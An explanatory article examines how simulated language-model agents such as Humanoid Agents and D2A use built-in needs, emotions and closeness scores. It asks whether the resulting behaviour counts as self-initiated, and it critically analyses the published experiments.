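# Built-in needs, emotions and drives in simulated agents, and whether they amount to initiative

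## Simulated agents and three meanings of acting without being told

A simulated agent is a character in a simulated world whose actions come from a language model, the same kind of system behind a chatbot. A program calls the model repeatedly to get the character's next action. Researchers use such characters to populate games, let people rehearse difficult conversations and try out theories about social behavior. Some designers also give the characters built-in needs: a number for hunger or tiredness, a label for mood, a score for closeness to each other character. The numbers change as simulated time passes, and the characters eat, nap and look for company without being asked.

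From the outside, this looks like initiative. At least four things could be supplying it: the changing number, the language model, the program that keeps calling the model, and the person who watches a figure cross a screen and describes it as hungry. The first to consider is the model, which does less on its own than its output suggests.

### What a language model does when called, and between calls

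A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and produces a continuation. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), writes this as a function, f(p) → a, where p is the prompt and a is the answer. Training fixes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine which answer comes out. Answering a prompt doesn't change them, so nothing carries over from one exchange to the next. If something from an earlier exchange ought to affect a later one, somebody has to write it into the later prompt.

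Chatbots appear to remember because the software around the model keeps a record of the conversation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as "stateless", meaning that the developer sends the whole conversation with every request. The developer can include earlier replies that Claude never wrote. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". Both companies will also store a conversation so that the developer need not resend it, but the model still produces nothing until another request comes in.

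A language model does nothing between calls. A person left alone in a room for an afternoon gets bored or hungry and eventually gets up, but no such process runs in the model between prompts. A gap of a week has the same effect on the model as a gap of a second unless the new prompt includes the date.

The nearest thing to an exception is in *Never Stop Thinking*, for which Li and Shi (2026) built voice agents that reason while the user is still talking. In one recorded exchange, the agent looked up the weather in Denver and spoke the forecast three seconds before the user had finished asking for it. The method works with an ordinary, unmodified text model, and about two hundred lines of code around the model make it look as if it runs on its own. Whenever a new fragment of speech arrives, this code closes the model's current stretch of reasoning, inserts the fragment and restarts the model.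 According to the paper, only the surrounding system keeps track of time.

Engineers call the code surrounding a language model a harness, and van Duijn and colleagues define an agent built on a language model as the model plus its harness. The harness writes the prompts, processes the answers and keeps any records the agent needs. Its most important part here is the loop, the program that calls the model at each step, whether or not anyone has asked for anything. Assistants used outside simulations can have a similar mechanism called a heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at set intervals. It is easy to credit the model with what the loop does, or the loop with what the model does. When a harness prompts a model to criticize its own earlier answer, the field calls this "self-reflection", but van Duijn and colleagues remark that it remains open to debate whether the model or the harness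 is reflecting. It is similarly unclear whether the model or the harness initiates behavior described as "self-initiated".

### The Generative Agents design

Later work on built-in needs started from the design in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). Its simulation had twenty-five characters living in Smallville, a small town in the style of the computer game *The Sims*, and the model behind ChatGPT at the time wrote what each one did.

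Each character begins as a paragraph of description. John Lin, for example, runs a pharmacy, loves to help people, and lives with his wife, a college teacher, and his son, who studies music. The program splits this paragraph at the semicolons and stores each phrase as one of John's first memories. It then adds a sentence for whatever John does or notices. The list soon grows too long for a prompt, so the program scores each memory by how recent, important and relevant to the present situation it is, and includes only the highest-scoring ones. Now and then it also has the model draw general conclusions from recent memories, and it stores these as memories too.

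Every morning the program gives the model a summary of the character and of the previous day, and the model writes a plan for the day with five to eight broad items. Further prompts break these down into hours and then into stretches of five to fifteen minutes. Park and colleagues use Klaus, a student, to show why the characters need plans. When they gave the model only Klaus's background and the time and asked what he should do now, each answer was sensible on its own, but he ate lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one. With a plan, he ate lunch once and then went to the library.

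These parts run in a loop. At each time step, a server updates the town and sends each character a record of what is within sight, and the program prompts the model to decide whether the character should continue with its plan or react to something. The answer changes the town, and the next step begins. The loop can continue through the night and into the next day without a human typing anything.

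The characters eat even though the design has no variable for hunger. When the model divided music student Eddy Lin's afternoon of composing into short items, it included a light snack at four o'clock. The snack most likely came from the training data. Park and colleagues built their system on the observation that language models learn a wide range of human behavior from text, and people who work through an afternoon often stop to eat. An afternoon snack is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that an agent has a drive.

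In a footnote, Park and colleagues say that verbs such as "eat" and "decide" are shorthand when applied to their characters. They compare the characters to animated Disney figures, whose behavior is meant to be believable and does not "imply genuine agency". Such verbs are also shorthand when applied to the characters discussed below.

### Needs as numbers that run down

A thermostat shows how a built-in need works. Suppose a household sets it to 20 degrees. This is the set point, the level that counts as satisfied. With the heater off, the house loses one degree an hour, which is the decay rate. The thermostat turns the heater back on when the room cools to 18 degrees, the threshold, because switching on at every small drop would wear the heater out. The heater therefore comes on again two hours after it goes off, without anyone touching a switch.

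Any quantity of this kind that is now at x and falls by r an hour reaches its threshold θ after (x − θ) / r hours.

A drive variable applies this idea to a simulated agent. It is a stored number or label for a need, an emotion or a relationship. It changes over time, and the program uses it to choose actions. *Humanoid Agents* (Wang, Chiu and Chiu, 2023) adds several drive variables to the Smallville design, including one for hunger called fullness. Fullness runs from 0 to 10, with full satisfaction at 10 as the set point, and falls by about one point every five hours, or 0.2 an hour. At 3 or below, the need counts as unmet, and the program starts to take it into account in the character's plans. A character who begins the day at 6 a.m. with a fullness of 5 and eats nothing will, on average, reach the threshold after (5 − 3) / 0.2 = 10 hours, at 4 p.m.

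Unlike a thermostat's reading, the character's fullness value doesn't measure anything. A room would cool even if nothing measured its temperature, but the character has no stomach, and its fullness falls only because the program lowers the number.

The thermostat also keeps the heater running until the room is back at the set point. In *Humanoid Agents*, an activity that involves eating adds a single point to fullness, and hunger stops affecting the agent's plans once fullness rises above 3. The threshold almost entirely determines when hunger affects planning, and the set point is little more than the top of the scale.

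The agent also differs from the thermostat in how it responds. The thermostat is wired to one heater, which can do only one thing. A fullness score of 3 doesn't trigger a fixed action. The program turns it into the words "slightly hungry" and puts them into a prompt along with the rest of the day's plan, and the language model writes what happens next. The number affects what the model writes only if it reaches the prompt. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes this point about external memory in general, noting that a system may have a fact stored without that fact being present when it chooses an action.

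### Three questions about a snack at 3 pm

For example, a character sits at a desk, and her plan lists work until dinner at 6 pm. Her fullness was 4 at 10 am, and she has eaten nothing since. At 3 pm it drops to 3, and she gets up, walks to the kitchen and takes an apple.

Nobody requested a snack at that moment, so the activity is self-initiated in the most literal sense. But "self-initiated" combines three questions that can have different answers: what started the activity just then, what selected it over other activities, and whose purpose it serves.

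Both the loop and the drive could be said to have started this process. At 3 pm the loop reached a new time step, and the program lowered her fullness from 4 to 3. It then compared fullness with the threshold and, because 3 was low enough, prompted the model to consider a change of plan. The drive variable explains why this happened at 3 pm and not at 2:45. Without the loop, there would have been no time steps, and her fullness would have stayed at 4.

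The philosopher Fred Dretske (2004) distinguished two kinds of cause in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*. A triggering cause is the event that comes just before an effect and regularly brings it about. A structuring cause is whatever arranged things so that the trigger has that effect. In Dretske's example, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and the programming are the structuring causes. The drop from 4 to 3 triggered the change of plan. The structuring causes include the designer's decision to put the threshold at 3 and the code that turns a 3 into "slightly hungry". Either kind of cause would be a correct answer to the question of why the character got up at 3 pm.

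"Slightly hungry" does not by itself explain the snack, because she could have finished her page and moved dinner forward. The model chose an apple now, and its input included the time of day, her description and her plan as well as those two words. Running the same afternoon again with fullness at 8 is one way to test how much the two words contributed. If she still goes for an apple, the drive did not select it. That is quite possible, since Eddy Lin's snack needed no hunger variable, and a description of Klaus and the time were enough to produce three lunches.

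The most contested of the three is whose purpose the snack serves. Within the simulation it serves the character's own purpose, since it brings her fullness back up to 4. But a designer gave her a fullness level so that characters would behave more like people. An activity can begin without a request and still serve somebody else's purpose. In Smallville, Park and colleagues gave one character, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. She then invited guests over two days, decorated the café and got a friend to help. The model generated these steps, and nobody requested them when they happened, but the party was the researchers' idea.

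Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, make a related distinction between two kinds of autonomy. A system is self-driven if it can keep going without human feedback. Its autonomy is authentic if its actions stem from its own individual experience and learning. Their example of a self-driven system is a robotic laboratory that forms hypotheses, runs experiments and uses the results to form new hypotheses, in pursuit of a goal that people set. They also hold that all autonomous systems, including living ones, start from goals set by a designer, which may be a programmer or, metaphorically, nature. If that is right, the fact that somebody else installed the character's hunger is not enough to show that it isn't hers, because people did not choose to get hungry either.

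The three answers change with the details of the example. If a user tells the agent at 3 pm to fetch an apple, the user has both started and selected the activity. If the agent's morning plan already included an apple at 3 pm, the model selected the activity hours earlier, the clock started it, and hunger played no part. Someone who saw only the agent walk to the kitchen could not tell these cases from the one in which fullness fell to 3.

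Work on agents that do useful jobs already separates some of these meanings. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) describes the loops that programmers now write for software agents and lists the trigger separately from the goal. The trigger can be a person, a schedule or an event such as newly submitted code. Schedules and events "remove the human from the act of starting", but the goal is still the one the human wrote down.

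The question comes up in AI safety because some arguments divide systems into tools that wait for requests and agents that act on their own, and this division affects how far people should trust a system and what fail-safes they should keep. *Against Coercion* (2026), for example, attributes the passivity of most public language models to their being built as "request-response systems" and predicts that continuously running systems will start their own actions. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) uses a finer scale, rating independent operation separately from how rigid a system's preferences are and how persistently it pursues a goal.

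## How Humanoid Agents builds in needs, emotions and closeness

The characters in Smallville plan a whole day every morning. Wang and colleagues thought people rarely plan a day in advance and then follow the plan exactly. A character who gets tired at 3 pm should be able to nap even if the plan puts bedtime at midnight, but the Smallville design has no record of tiredness to prompt a nap. Wang and colleagues borrowed the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive System 1 thinking and slow, deliberate System 2 thinking. They classed Smallville's planning as System 2 and set out to add System 1 through needs, emotions and closeness to other characters.

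Humanoid Agents keeps the day plan and the loop, and adds stored values for each character and a few extra prompts. ChatGPT 3.5 answers all the prompts, old and new.

### What the program stores

Each character has five needs, scored from 0 to 10: fullness, social contact, fun, health and energy. Energy starts the day at 10, because people usually wake up rested, and the other four start at 5.

On the Humanoid Agents software download page, *Platform for Simulating Human-like Generative Agents*, a need is just a record with six fields. For hunger, these are the name ("fullness"), the starting value (5), the adjective for when the need is unmet ("hungry"), the action that satisfies it ("eating food"), the chance that it falls in any one time step (0.05) and a line of explanation. Users can add thirst by writing another record in the same format, and the code will handle it exactly as it handles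 hunger. The format has no field for harm, so a character whose fullness stays at 0 is "extremely hungry" but carries on with the day.

An emotion is a single label: angry, sad, afraid, surprised, happy, disgusted or neutral. Characters start neutral. The label has no number, so a character can't be slightly angry, and anger doesn't fade with time. It lasts until an activity or conversation replaces it.

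Closeness is a score from 0 to 30 that each character has for each of the others. Below 5 counts as distant, 5 to 9 as rather close, 10 to 14 as close, and 15 or more as very close. The default starting score is 5, but in the two worlds based on sitcoms the characters start between 1 and 5, depending on how well they know each other. Two characters' scores for each other can differ, so John Lin could in principle feel close to his son Eddy while Eddy feels distant from him.

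Needs, emotions and closeness are all drive variables, but only needs change simply because time passes. Emotions and closeness scores change in response to events. So if a drive makes a character in an empty room get up at a particular moment, that drive must be a need.

### One fifteen-minute step

A simulated day runs from 6 am to midnight in 72 steps of fifteen minutes. At each step, the character carries out the next item in the plan, and then the program updates the stored values.

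Humanoid Agents prompts the model with a yes/no question for each of five needs to decide how an activity affects them. The question for fullness is whether the activity involves eating food, and the question for energy is whether it involves resting or having a break. A yes raises the score for that need by one point. After a no, the score may randomly fall by one point. Another prompt has the model pick the emotion that the activity expresses.

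Because the questions come up at every fifteen-minute step, fullness rises with the length of a meal, regardless of how much the agent eats. An hour's lunch adds four points, while a large meal eaten in fifteen minutes adds one, the same as an apple.

The program then checks the character's needs and emotion. If every need is above 3 and the emotion is neutral, the character moves on to the next item in the plan. Otherwise the program describes the values in words in a prompt. A fullness of 3 becomes "slightly hungry", 2 becomes "hungry", 1 becomes "very hungry" and 0 becomes "extremely hungry". The model answers whether the character should change the plan and, if so, how, in one sentence. If the model suggests a change, another prompt has it rewrite the rest of the plan. In Wang and colleagues' example, a very hungry character whose next full meal is three hours away has a snack while continuing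 with the current activity.

It is hard to see this as System 1, Kahneman's term for fast thinking that is effortless and immediate. Here, hunger affects the character's behavior through a written description attached to a deliberate question about the plan, which the model that wrote the plan also answers. The number determines only when the question is asked. Later designs left less of the answer to the model. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) kept the same five needs but had the program calculate their priorities, and *CitySim* (2025) has a fixed ranking that puts hunger first.

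When two characters are in the same place, the model decides whether one of them wants to talk and about what. The two then take turns until one stops replying or they reach ten turns. Conversations have their own prompts, which include a sentence about closeness, for example that John Lin is feeling close to Eddy Lin. Afterwards, the model judges whether each character enjoyed the conversation. That character's closeness to the other rises by one point if so and falls by one if not, so a pair that starts at 5 needs at least five enjoyable conversations to become close.

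### How fast the needs run down

If a character does nothing all day that satisfies any of its needs, the decay rates that Wang and colleagues published give these average times.

| Need | Value at 6 am | Average fall per hour | Reaches 3 at about | Word in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social contact | 5 | 0.8 | 8:30 am | lonely |
| Fun | 5 | 0.8 | 8:30 am | bored |
| Energy | 10 | 1 | 1 pm | tired |
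| Fullness | 5 | 0.2 | 4 pm | hungry |
| Health | 5 | 0.2 | 4 pm | unwell |

Energy has seven points to lose and drops by one an hour, which takes until 1 pm. Fun has two points to lose and drops by 0.8 an hour, which takes two and a half hours. Such a character would be bored and lonely before 9 am and hungry at 4 pm.

These are averages, and individual days vary widely. The 0.05 on the download page is the probability that fullness drops by one point at each step without food. Five hours contain twenty steps, so fullness drops by an average of one point in that time. If the draws are independent, a character who eats nothing has about a one in four chance of being slightly hungry by 11 am, and about a one in eight chance of still not being hungry at midnight. The time at which a hungry character gets up for a snack therefore depends a good deal on chance.

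Wang and colleagues based the rates on how often the characters' activities satisfied each need, not on human physiology, so that the needs would have enough influence on behavior. Fun falls four times as fast as fullness because the model generates so many activities that count as fun. This is a sensible way to tune a game, but it means the researchers designed the needs to have some influence on behavior before they reported that influence as a finding.

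Even with this tuning, the needs probably don't influence the characters for much of an ordinary day. In the normal runs, the characters spent an average of 2.75 hours eating, or eleven steps, which can add up to eleven points of fullness, while the other 61 steps take away about three. They spent eleven hours on things they enjoyed, for up to 44 points of fun against a loss of about six. The scale stops at 10, so most of these gains have no effect, but a character would rarely be at 3 or below in either need on such a day. Energy is the most likely to fall that low, since it drops fastest and people tend to plan their rest for the evening.

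### Checking the program's answers against people

All of this depends on the model answering the yes/no questions correctly. Wang and colleagues checked its answers for one simulated day in the Lin household, whose two characters did 144 activities in total. They compared the model's answers with the majority vote of three volunteers who answered the same questions.

Humanoid Agents reports the results as micro-F1, which for a yes/no question like this is the share of activities on which the model and the majority of volunteers agreed. The score was 0.97 for fullness, 0.86 for energy, 0.74 for social contact, 0.69 for health and 0.66 for fun. It was 0.84 for the emotion expressed in an activity, and 0.90 for whether a conversation brought two characters closer, though the closeness score came from a smaller set of thirty judgments. The volunteers also mostly agreed with one another. Their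 Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was above 0.8 for every need but only 0.56 for closeness.

The model's agreement of 0.66 on fun is lower than a program that always answered "no" would have scored. The volunteers found only 15 of the 144 activities enjoyable, so such a program would have agreed with them on the other 129, for a score of 0.90. On health, it would have scored 0.95. It would be useless for running a simulation, since no need would ever rise, but the comparison gives an idea of how poor the model's answers were.

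In nearly all its mistakes, the model counted an activity as meeting a need when the volunteers did not. It counted 64 activities as enjoyable, and the published percentages imply that these included all 15 that the volunteers chose, plus 49 others. It counted getting feedback from a professor as fun, handing out medicine at the pharmacy as improving John Lin's own health, and checking the inventory as social, although the description mentioned nobody else.

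Judging activities this generously weakens the drives. If stocktaking counts as relieving loneliness, a character who works alone all day never gets lonely enough for the program to mention it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model with better common sense would make fewer such errors, and today's models very likely would. The decay rates would then need retuning, because they suited the old answers. If only the 15 activities that the volunteers judged enjoyable had counted, each of the Lins would have gained seven or eight points of fun during the day and lost about thirteen. Unless they changed their plans, they would have been bored for much of the day.

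The volunteers judged what kind of activity each item was, not whether a real shopkeeper would have spent the day that way. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied that second question for office workers in *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*. They recorded a shared office for a 43-hour working week and compared the footage with simulated days for its five most regular occupants. The simulated workers had no hunger or energy scores, so the study doesn't test built-in needs, but it does show how a believable day can be wrong. When the researchers gave the simulation statistics about how the real workers moved between activities, the overall mix of activities came closest to the recordings, but the days broke up into too many short pieces and each worker varied too little from one day to the next.

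### Starting the day with a need at zero

To test how needs affect behavior, Wang and colleagues set one need at a time to zero at 6 am and left everything else as usual. They did this for eight characters: the two Lins, three from the sitcom *Friends* and three from *The Big Bang Theory*. They then compared how long each character spent satisfying that need on that day and on a normal day.

| Need set to zero | Hours spent on it in a normal day | Average change | Range across the eight characters |
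|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 2.75 | +156% | +53% to +240% |
| Energy | 5.75 | +56% | −39% to +153% |
| Fullness | 2.75 | +35% | −45% to +112% |
| Social contact | 8.75 | +12% | −15% to +34% |
| Fun | 11 | −9% | −26% to +12% |

The result for health is more convincing than the others, because all eight characters spent more time on it. Rachel from *Friends* woke up extremely hungry and spent 45% less time eating than on her normal day. Sheldon from *The Big Bang Theory* woke up extremely tired and rested 39% less. Each figure compares one simulated day with another, and both the model's answers and the decay of the needs vary from run to run, so a single character's result could easily be due to chance.

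The average increase for hunger is about what one would expect from the mechanism. A character who starts at 0 needs four steps of eating, or one hour, to reach 4, and hunger then drops out of the planning prompts. An extra 35% on 2.75 hours is just under an hour, though this calculation is rough because the 35% is an average of eight percentages. The same reasoning explains why time spent on fun doesn't increase. One hour of enjoyment is enough to clear the boredom, and the day already includes eleven hours of it.

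Health doesn't fit this pattern, because the increase is more than four hours even though four steps would have been enough there too. When told that a character is extremely unwell, the model may fill the rest of the day with doctors and bed rest, and the character may keep following that plan after the health score has recovered.

Wang and colleagues point instead to the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who held that people meet bodily needs and safety before seeking company and enjoyment. The program contains no such ranking, so if the characters follow Maslow's order, the model must have learned it from human writing. But the order in the table also has more ordinary explanations. It is much easier to double 2.75 hours than eleven, as Wang and colleagues partly acknowledge when they note how much time the characters already spend on company and fun. Energy was also changed more than the other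 needs, because it normally starts at 10 and they start at 5. A rested character has about seven hours before tiredness affects the plan, while an exhausted one is affected from the start.

The choice of comparison is a bigger problem for anyone interested in initiative. The normal days also had needs, with the same decay rates and threshold. They had a full plan from 6 am to midnight too, and the loop would have taken the characters through it whatever their scores. No character in either condition ever had an empty hour. Setting health to zero made the characters spend more of the day on health and less on other things. This is evidence that a drive variable can affect which activity the model selects, but not that a drive can start activity where there would otherwise have been none. Testing that would require removing the needs, the plan or both. Some later teams did run ablations, which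 are experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributed.

The low scores also changed how often the model had to reconsider. When a character has a need at 0, the model is asked at the very first step whether to change the plan, while for a character with comfortable scores it may not be asked for hours. Being asked could itself affect what the model does. Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) report something similar in *E2Sim*, from preliminary runs of a simulation of everyday life. They gave a model a work goal for each slot of the day and told it to consider life needs as well. The model wrote unrealistic personal activities into every slot and emphasized them over the work. The instruction to consider needs was enough to produce this, without a declining score. They ended up using separate prompts to propose the work goals and the life goals.

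So some of the extra eating and resting in Humanoid Agents may come from the question rather than the hunger. This would be easy to test by asking the model the same question at the same steps while telling it that the character is comfortably full.

### Emotions held fixed all day

The same method didn't work for emotions, because they changed too quickly. A character who woke up sad could be neutral again after washing. Wang and colleagues therefore switched off emotion updates to keep the character in one emotion from 6 am to midnight, and counted how many of the day's 72 activities expressed it.

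Characters whose emotion was fixed as anger had on average 15 more angry activities than on a normal day. Sadness and fear each added 10 activities matching the emotion, disgust added 4 and surprise added 1, while characters fixed as happy had 3 fewer happy activities. The angry characters went for a run to release their anger, the sad ones looked for a trusted friend, and the disgusted ones did breathing exercises.

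In one respect this is stronger evidence than the experiment on needs. The normal days contained hardly any angry or frightened activities, so the fixed emotion added activities that the plan would not have included. But this took a lot of prompting, because any emotion other than neutral triggers the question about changing the plan. An angry character was therefore asked that question at each of the day's 72 steps, and angry activities rose by an average of only 15, which left most steps for other things. The increase was 7 for John Lin and 23 for Leonard from *The Big Bang Theory*.

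An emotion that can't change is also not much of a drive. "Angry" then works like "friendly" or "kind" in a character's description, as a fixed adjective the model takes into account whenever it writes. In the experiment, ChatGPT 3.5 wrote different activities for an angry person than for a calm one. This doesn't show whether emotions that come and go, as they do in the system's ordinary runs, have any noticeable effect over a day.

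Wang and colleagues suggest that happy activities dropped because a happy character feels free to work on long-term goals that are less fun at the time. Joey from *Friends* did practice his acting more, and Sheldon did more research. But Joey had 18 fewer happy activities and Penny from *The Big Bang Theory* had 16 more, so the average change of −3 gives little basis for an explanation.

### Closeness and the length of conversations

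In the last experiment, Wang and colleagues gave every pair of characters the same closeness score, either 0, 5, 10 or 15, and looked at the first five conversations in each world. The average number of turns rose with closeness and then fell:

| Closeness | Lin family | *Friends* | *The Big Bang Theory* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant (0) | 5.4 | 6.8 | 8.3 |
| Rather close (5) | 7.25 | 7.8 | 8.8 |
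| Close (10) | 6.2 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| Very close (15) | 6.0 | 7.2 | 8.0 |

Wang and colleagues liken this to how people talk, where distant acquaintances say little, friends say more, and people who are very close can dispense with politeness. They suggest that the Lins peak earlier because a father and son can be comfortable saying less.

That may be right, but averages over five conversations are weak evidence for it. The ten-turn limit also lowers the highest average, 9.8 turns, because nearly all of those conversations must have reached the limit. The evidence from the share of positive remarks is even weaker. In the Lin household, 88.9% of remarks were positive for a distant pair and 96.8% for a close one. Given the number of turns, that means three remarks out of 27 weren't positive for the distant pair, against one out of 31 for the close pair. A single remark, such as Eddy asking his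 father a little pointedly why someone else had washed the dishes, is enough to change the percentage.

The experiment also counts turns only in conversations that took place. The model can use closeness, among other things, to decide whether a character wants to talk, but Wang and colleagues didn't report whether close characters started more conversations or went looking for each other.

In *Exploring and Controlling Diversity in LLM-Agent Conversation*, Chu, Chen and Nakayama (2024) took twenty conversations from the Smallville records and added random values for needs, emotions and closeness in the style of Humanoid Agents. The additions averaged 20 words, only about 1% of the prompt, which ran to about 2,100 words excluding instructions. The character's memories took up about 1,300 words.

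Chu and colleagues then had a small open model, LLaMA 3, write each conversation ten times and measured how much the ten versions differed, using the share of three-word sequences that were unique. Adding the drives raised this share only slightly, from 0.535 to 0.546. Removing the memories raised it to 0.636, so the memories had a much larger effect, making the versions more alike. The drives may well have changed what the characters said, since a character who complained of hunger in all ten versions would hardly affect this measure.

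## Agents that choose activities to satisfy a list of desires

The characters in Humanoid Agents always had a plan for the day, so their needs could change an activity but never had to fill an empty hour. The Desire-driven Autonomous Agent, or D2A, has no day plan. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy*, presented it as an alternative to agents that need an explicit task or reward before they do anything. (They are a different team from the one that built Humanoid Agents.)

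In their main experiments, a character called Alice lives in a closed house with a kitchen, a living area, a bedroom and a bathroom. The house exists only as text. The same language model, LLaMA 3.1, writes both what Alice does and what happens as a result. Alice has eleven desires, each with a score from 0 to 10. The list draws on Maslow's theory of needs and includes hunger, thirst and sleepiness as well as social contact and spiritual satisfaction.

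Each desire also has an expected level, or set point, which comes from the adjectives in the character's profile. If Alice is "extremely sociable", she needs a high score for social contact to count as satisfied, and a milder adjective would lower the score she needs. In Humanoid Agents, by contrast, hunger started to matter at 3 for every character.

### One step of Alice's day

At each step, the program asks the model a fixed set of questions to turn Alice's scores into sentences about how she feels. The next prompt combines these sentences with her profile, her surroundings and a record of her past actions. The model proposes three activities that might help satisfy her desires, predicts how each would affect them, and compares the predictions to pick one. The simulator then describes what happened, and the model updates the scores to match. Scores also get worse at random over time, so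 hunger returns after a meal.

Suppose Alice is very hungry and a little lonely. The model might propose cooking eggs, phoning a friend and reading on the sofa. It might then predict that the eggs would end her hunger but leave her lonely, that the call would end her loneliness but leave her hungry, and that reading would help with neither. It would probably choose the eggs. The program never gives the model a number for how far each desire is from being satisfied, so the model has to estimate that from the description of her feelings and from a profile that calls her sociable.

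D2A prompts the model for an activity at every step, even if all eleven of Alice's desires are at their expected levels. Because no threshold has to be crossed before she acts, her desires can affect only which activity the model selects, not when she acts. In this respect, drives have a smaller role in D2A than in Humanoid Agents, where a drop in fullness from 4 to 3 could prompt a change of plan at that moment.

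### The dissatisfaction score

Wang and colleagues measure how well an agent looks after its desires with a single number, dissatisfaction. For each desire, they subtract the current level from the expected level, count any surplus as zero, and add up the results:

dissatisfaction = Σ max(expected − current, 0)

The table shows this calculation for three desires before and after Alice eats a meal alone, using invented numbers. D2A reverses the scale for hunger, thirst and sleepiness, so a very hungry character has a high hunger score. The table therefore uses fullness instead of hunger.

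| Desire | Expected | Before the meal | Shortfall | After the meal | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fullness | 8 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Social contact | 9 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Spiritual satisfaction | 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Dissatisfaction | | | 8 | | 4 |

The meal halves her dissatisfaction even though she has become lonelier. Her extra point of fullness doesn't make up for any of the loneliness, because the formula ignores surpluses. If her profile made her less sociable, with an expected level of 5 for social contact, the same scores after the meal would give a dissatisfaction of 0.

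All desires count equally, whatever their place in Maslow's ranking. Being five points short on food is as bad as being five points short on spiritual satisfaction, or one point short on each of five desires.

### Which agent seemed more human

Wang and colleagues compared D2A with three other designs. ReAct has the model reason in words before each action. BabyAGI keeps a prioritized list of tasks and takes the next one. LLMob infers a character's motives from the profile and generates the activities such a person would most likely do. Each design controlled Alice fifteen times from the same starting point.

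OpenAI's GPT-4o then read two sequences of activities at a time and chose the more human-like one, based on how natural, coherent and plausible each was. It compared 100 pairs of sequences for every two designs. Another model had first rewritten all the sequences in a similar style, because differences in style between the designs could sway GPT-4o's choices. Wang and colleagues also checked those choices against human judgments and found high agreement.

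Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that D2A beat all three rivals, but their figure shows the opposite if read according to its caption. The caption says that each cell in the grid gives the win rate of the agent on the vertical axis against the agent on the horizontal axis. D2A's row contains 0.15, 0.28 and 0.34, which would mean that it lost every matchup heavily, while its column contains 0.85, 0.72 and 0.66. The most likely explanation is that the caption swaps the axes, since the accompanying discussion explains at length why each rival did worse. The project page repeats the same caption, so it doesn't confirm this.

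If the column is right, D2A won between 66% and 85% of its comparisons. Even 66% would be well above chance for 100 independent comparisons, but these weren't independent, because they drew repeatedly on fifteen sequences per design.

Desires may have helped D2A by making its activities less repetitive. BabyAGI kept returning to activities that served Alice's spiritual satisfaction, and LLMob kept returning to the habits in her profile. In D2A, a desire becomes less urgent once Alice has satisfied it, which plausibly leads the model to choose something else. But the four designs differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of desires. For example, only D2A drew up three options at each step and predicted the outcome of each.

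An agent can seem human without acting on its own initiative. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs on the same thirty assigned goals, such as preparing dinner or cleaning the kitchen. A language model scored the results out of 100 for naturalness, coherence and fit with the character's personality. D2A averaged 72.02, and the paper's own design averaged 88.21. That design adds habits, which are actions that a cue in the surroundings sets off whether or not they serve the goal. D2A was at some disadvantage, since its designers meant it to find its own goals. But the agent that scored highest for human-likeness was given its goal from outside, so a high score can't be evidence that an agent set its own.

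### Rivals that couldn't see the scores

The dissatisfaction score measures the desires more directly. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues started all four designs from the same random levels and ran each one three times for eight steps. D2A ended with much lower dissatisfaction than the others, and its results varied less between runs.

However, only D2A received descriptions of the desire levels. The program tracked the same desires for ReAct, BabyAGI and LLMob, but Wang and colleagues hid them from the models choosing the activities, to keep each rival's own method of choosing intact and to see what D2A's additions contributed. The result shows that a model can use a description of its character's desires to choose activities that better satisfy them, but not that D2A is better at deciding what to do in general, because a rival could choose a sensible activity and still score badly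 for neglecting a desire that was hidden from it.

D2A's advantage largely disappeared in another experiment, where every desire started at 5 to represent an ordinary morning and the runs lasted twelve steps. Wang and colleagues think this is because almost anything Alice did would help when all her desires were moderately low. Three people also took turns controlling Alice, and they reduced dissatisfaction more than any of the designs did, with D2A coming closest.

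Wang and colleagues give two accounts of what the human players knew, and the difference changes what the result means. In describing the setup, they say that the players received the same desire values as D2A. In reporting the results, they say that the players received only a description of the house and had to propose activities as if they lived there. If the players saw the values, people are better than LLaMA 3.1 at the same task. If they didn't, they satisfied the eleven desires better with an ordinary sense of how a morning goes than D2A did with an explicit account of those desires.

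In *Bridging Values and Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later compared the designs, giving each the same information, including a description of the character's values and how rested and well fed it was at the start. They scored each design by how much its activities furthered those values. D2A scored 11.91, Plan-and-Solve, which writes one plan and carries it out, scored 11.80, and ReAct scored 7.60. Scores within each design varied by about three to six points, so the difference between D2A and Plan-and-Solve is not meaningful.

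The version of D2A in this test had no decaying desires. It proposed three complete plans, picked the best and carried it out. The test shows that choosing among three proposals adds little when rivals have the same information. It doesn't show that D2A's advantage came entirely from seeing the levels, because decaying desires weren't tested under those conditions.

### What happened when D2A got a plan

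When Wang and colleagues removed the step that puts the scores into words, dissatisfaction fell more slowly, so the model evidently made better use of a description than of a bare number. The desires can guide a choice only among activities the model has proposed. Reducing the number of proposals from three to one also slowed the improvement at first, and increasing it to five helped.

Wang and colleagues also gave D2A a planning component that laid out the next few hours and updated the plan according to Alice's current desires. The agent then did slightly worse at keeping her satisfied. They suggest that it tended to stick to the plan after her desires had changed, and that when planning in hourly blocks it couldn't predict which desires would have fallen furthest by the start of each block. *CitySim* deals with this conflict by letting needs interrupt plans.

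D2A's prompt, unlike Klaus's in Smallville, includes a record of earlier activities and a description of how hungry Alice is now. Either should be enough to prevent another lunch half an hour after the last, which may explain the apparent contradiction with Klaus's three lunches.

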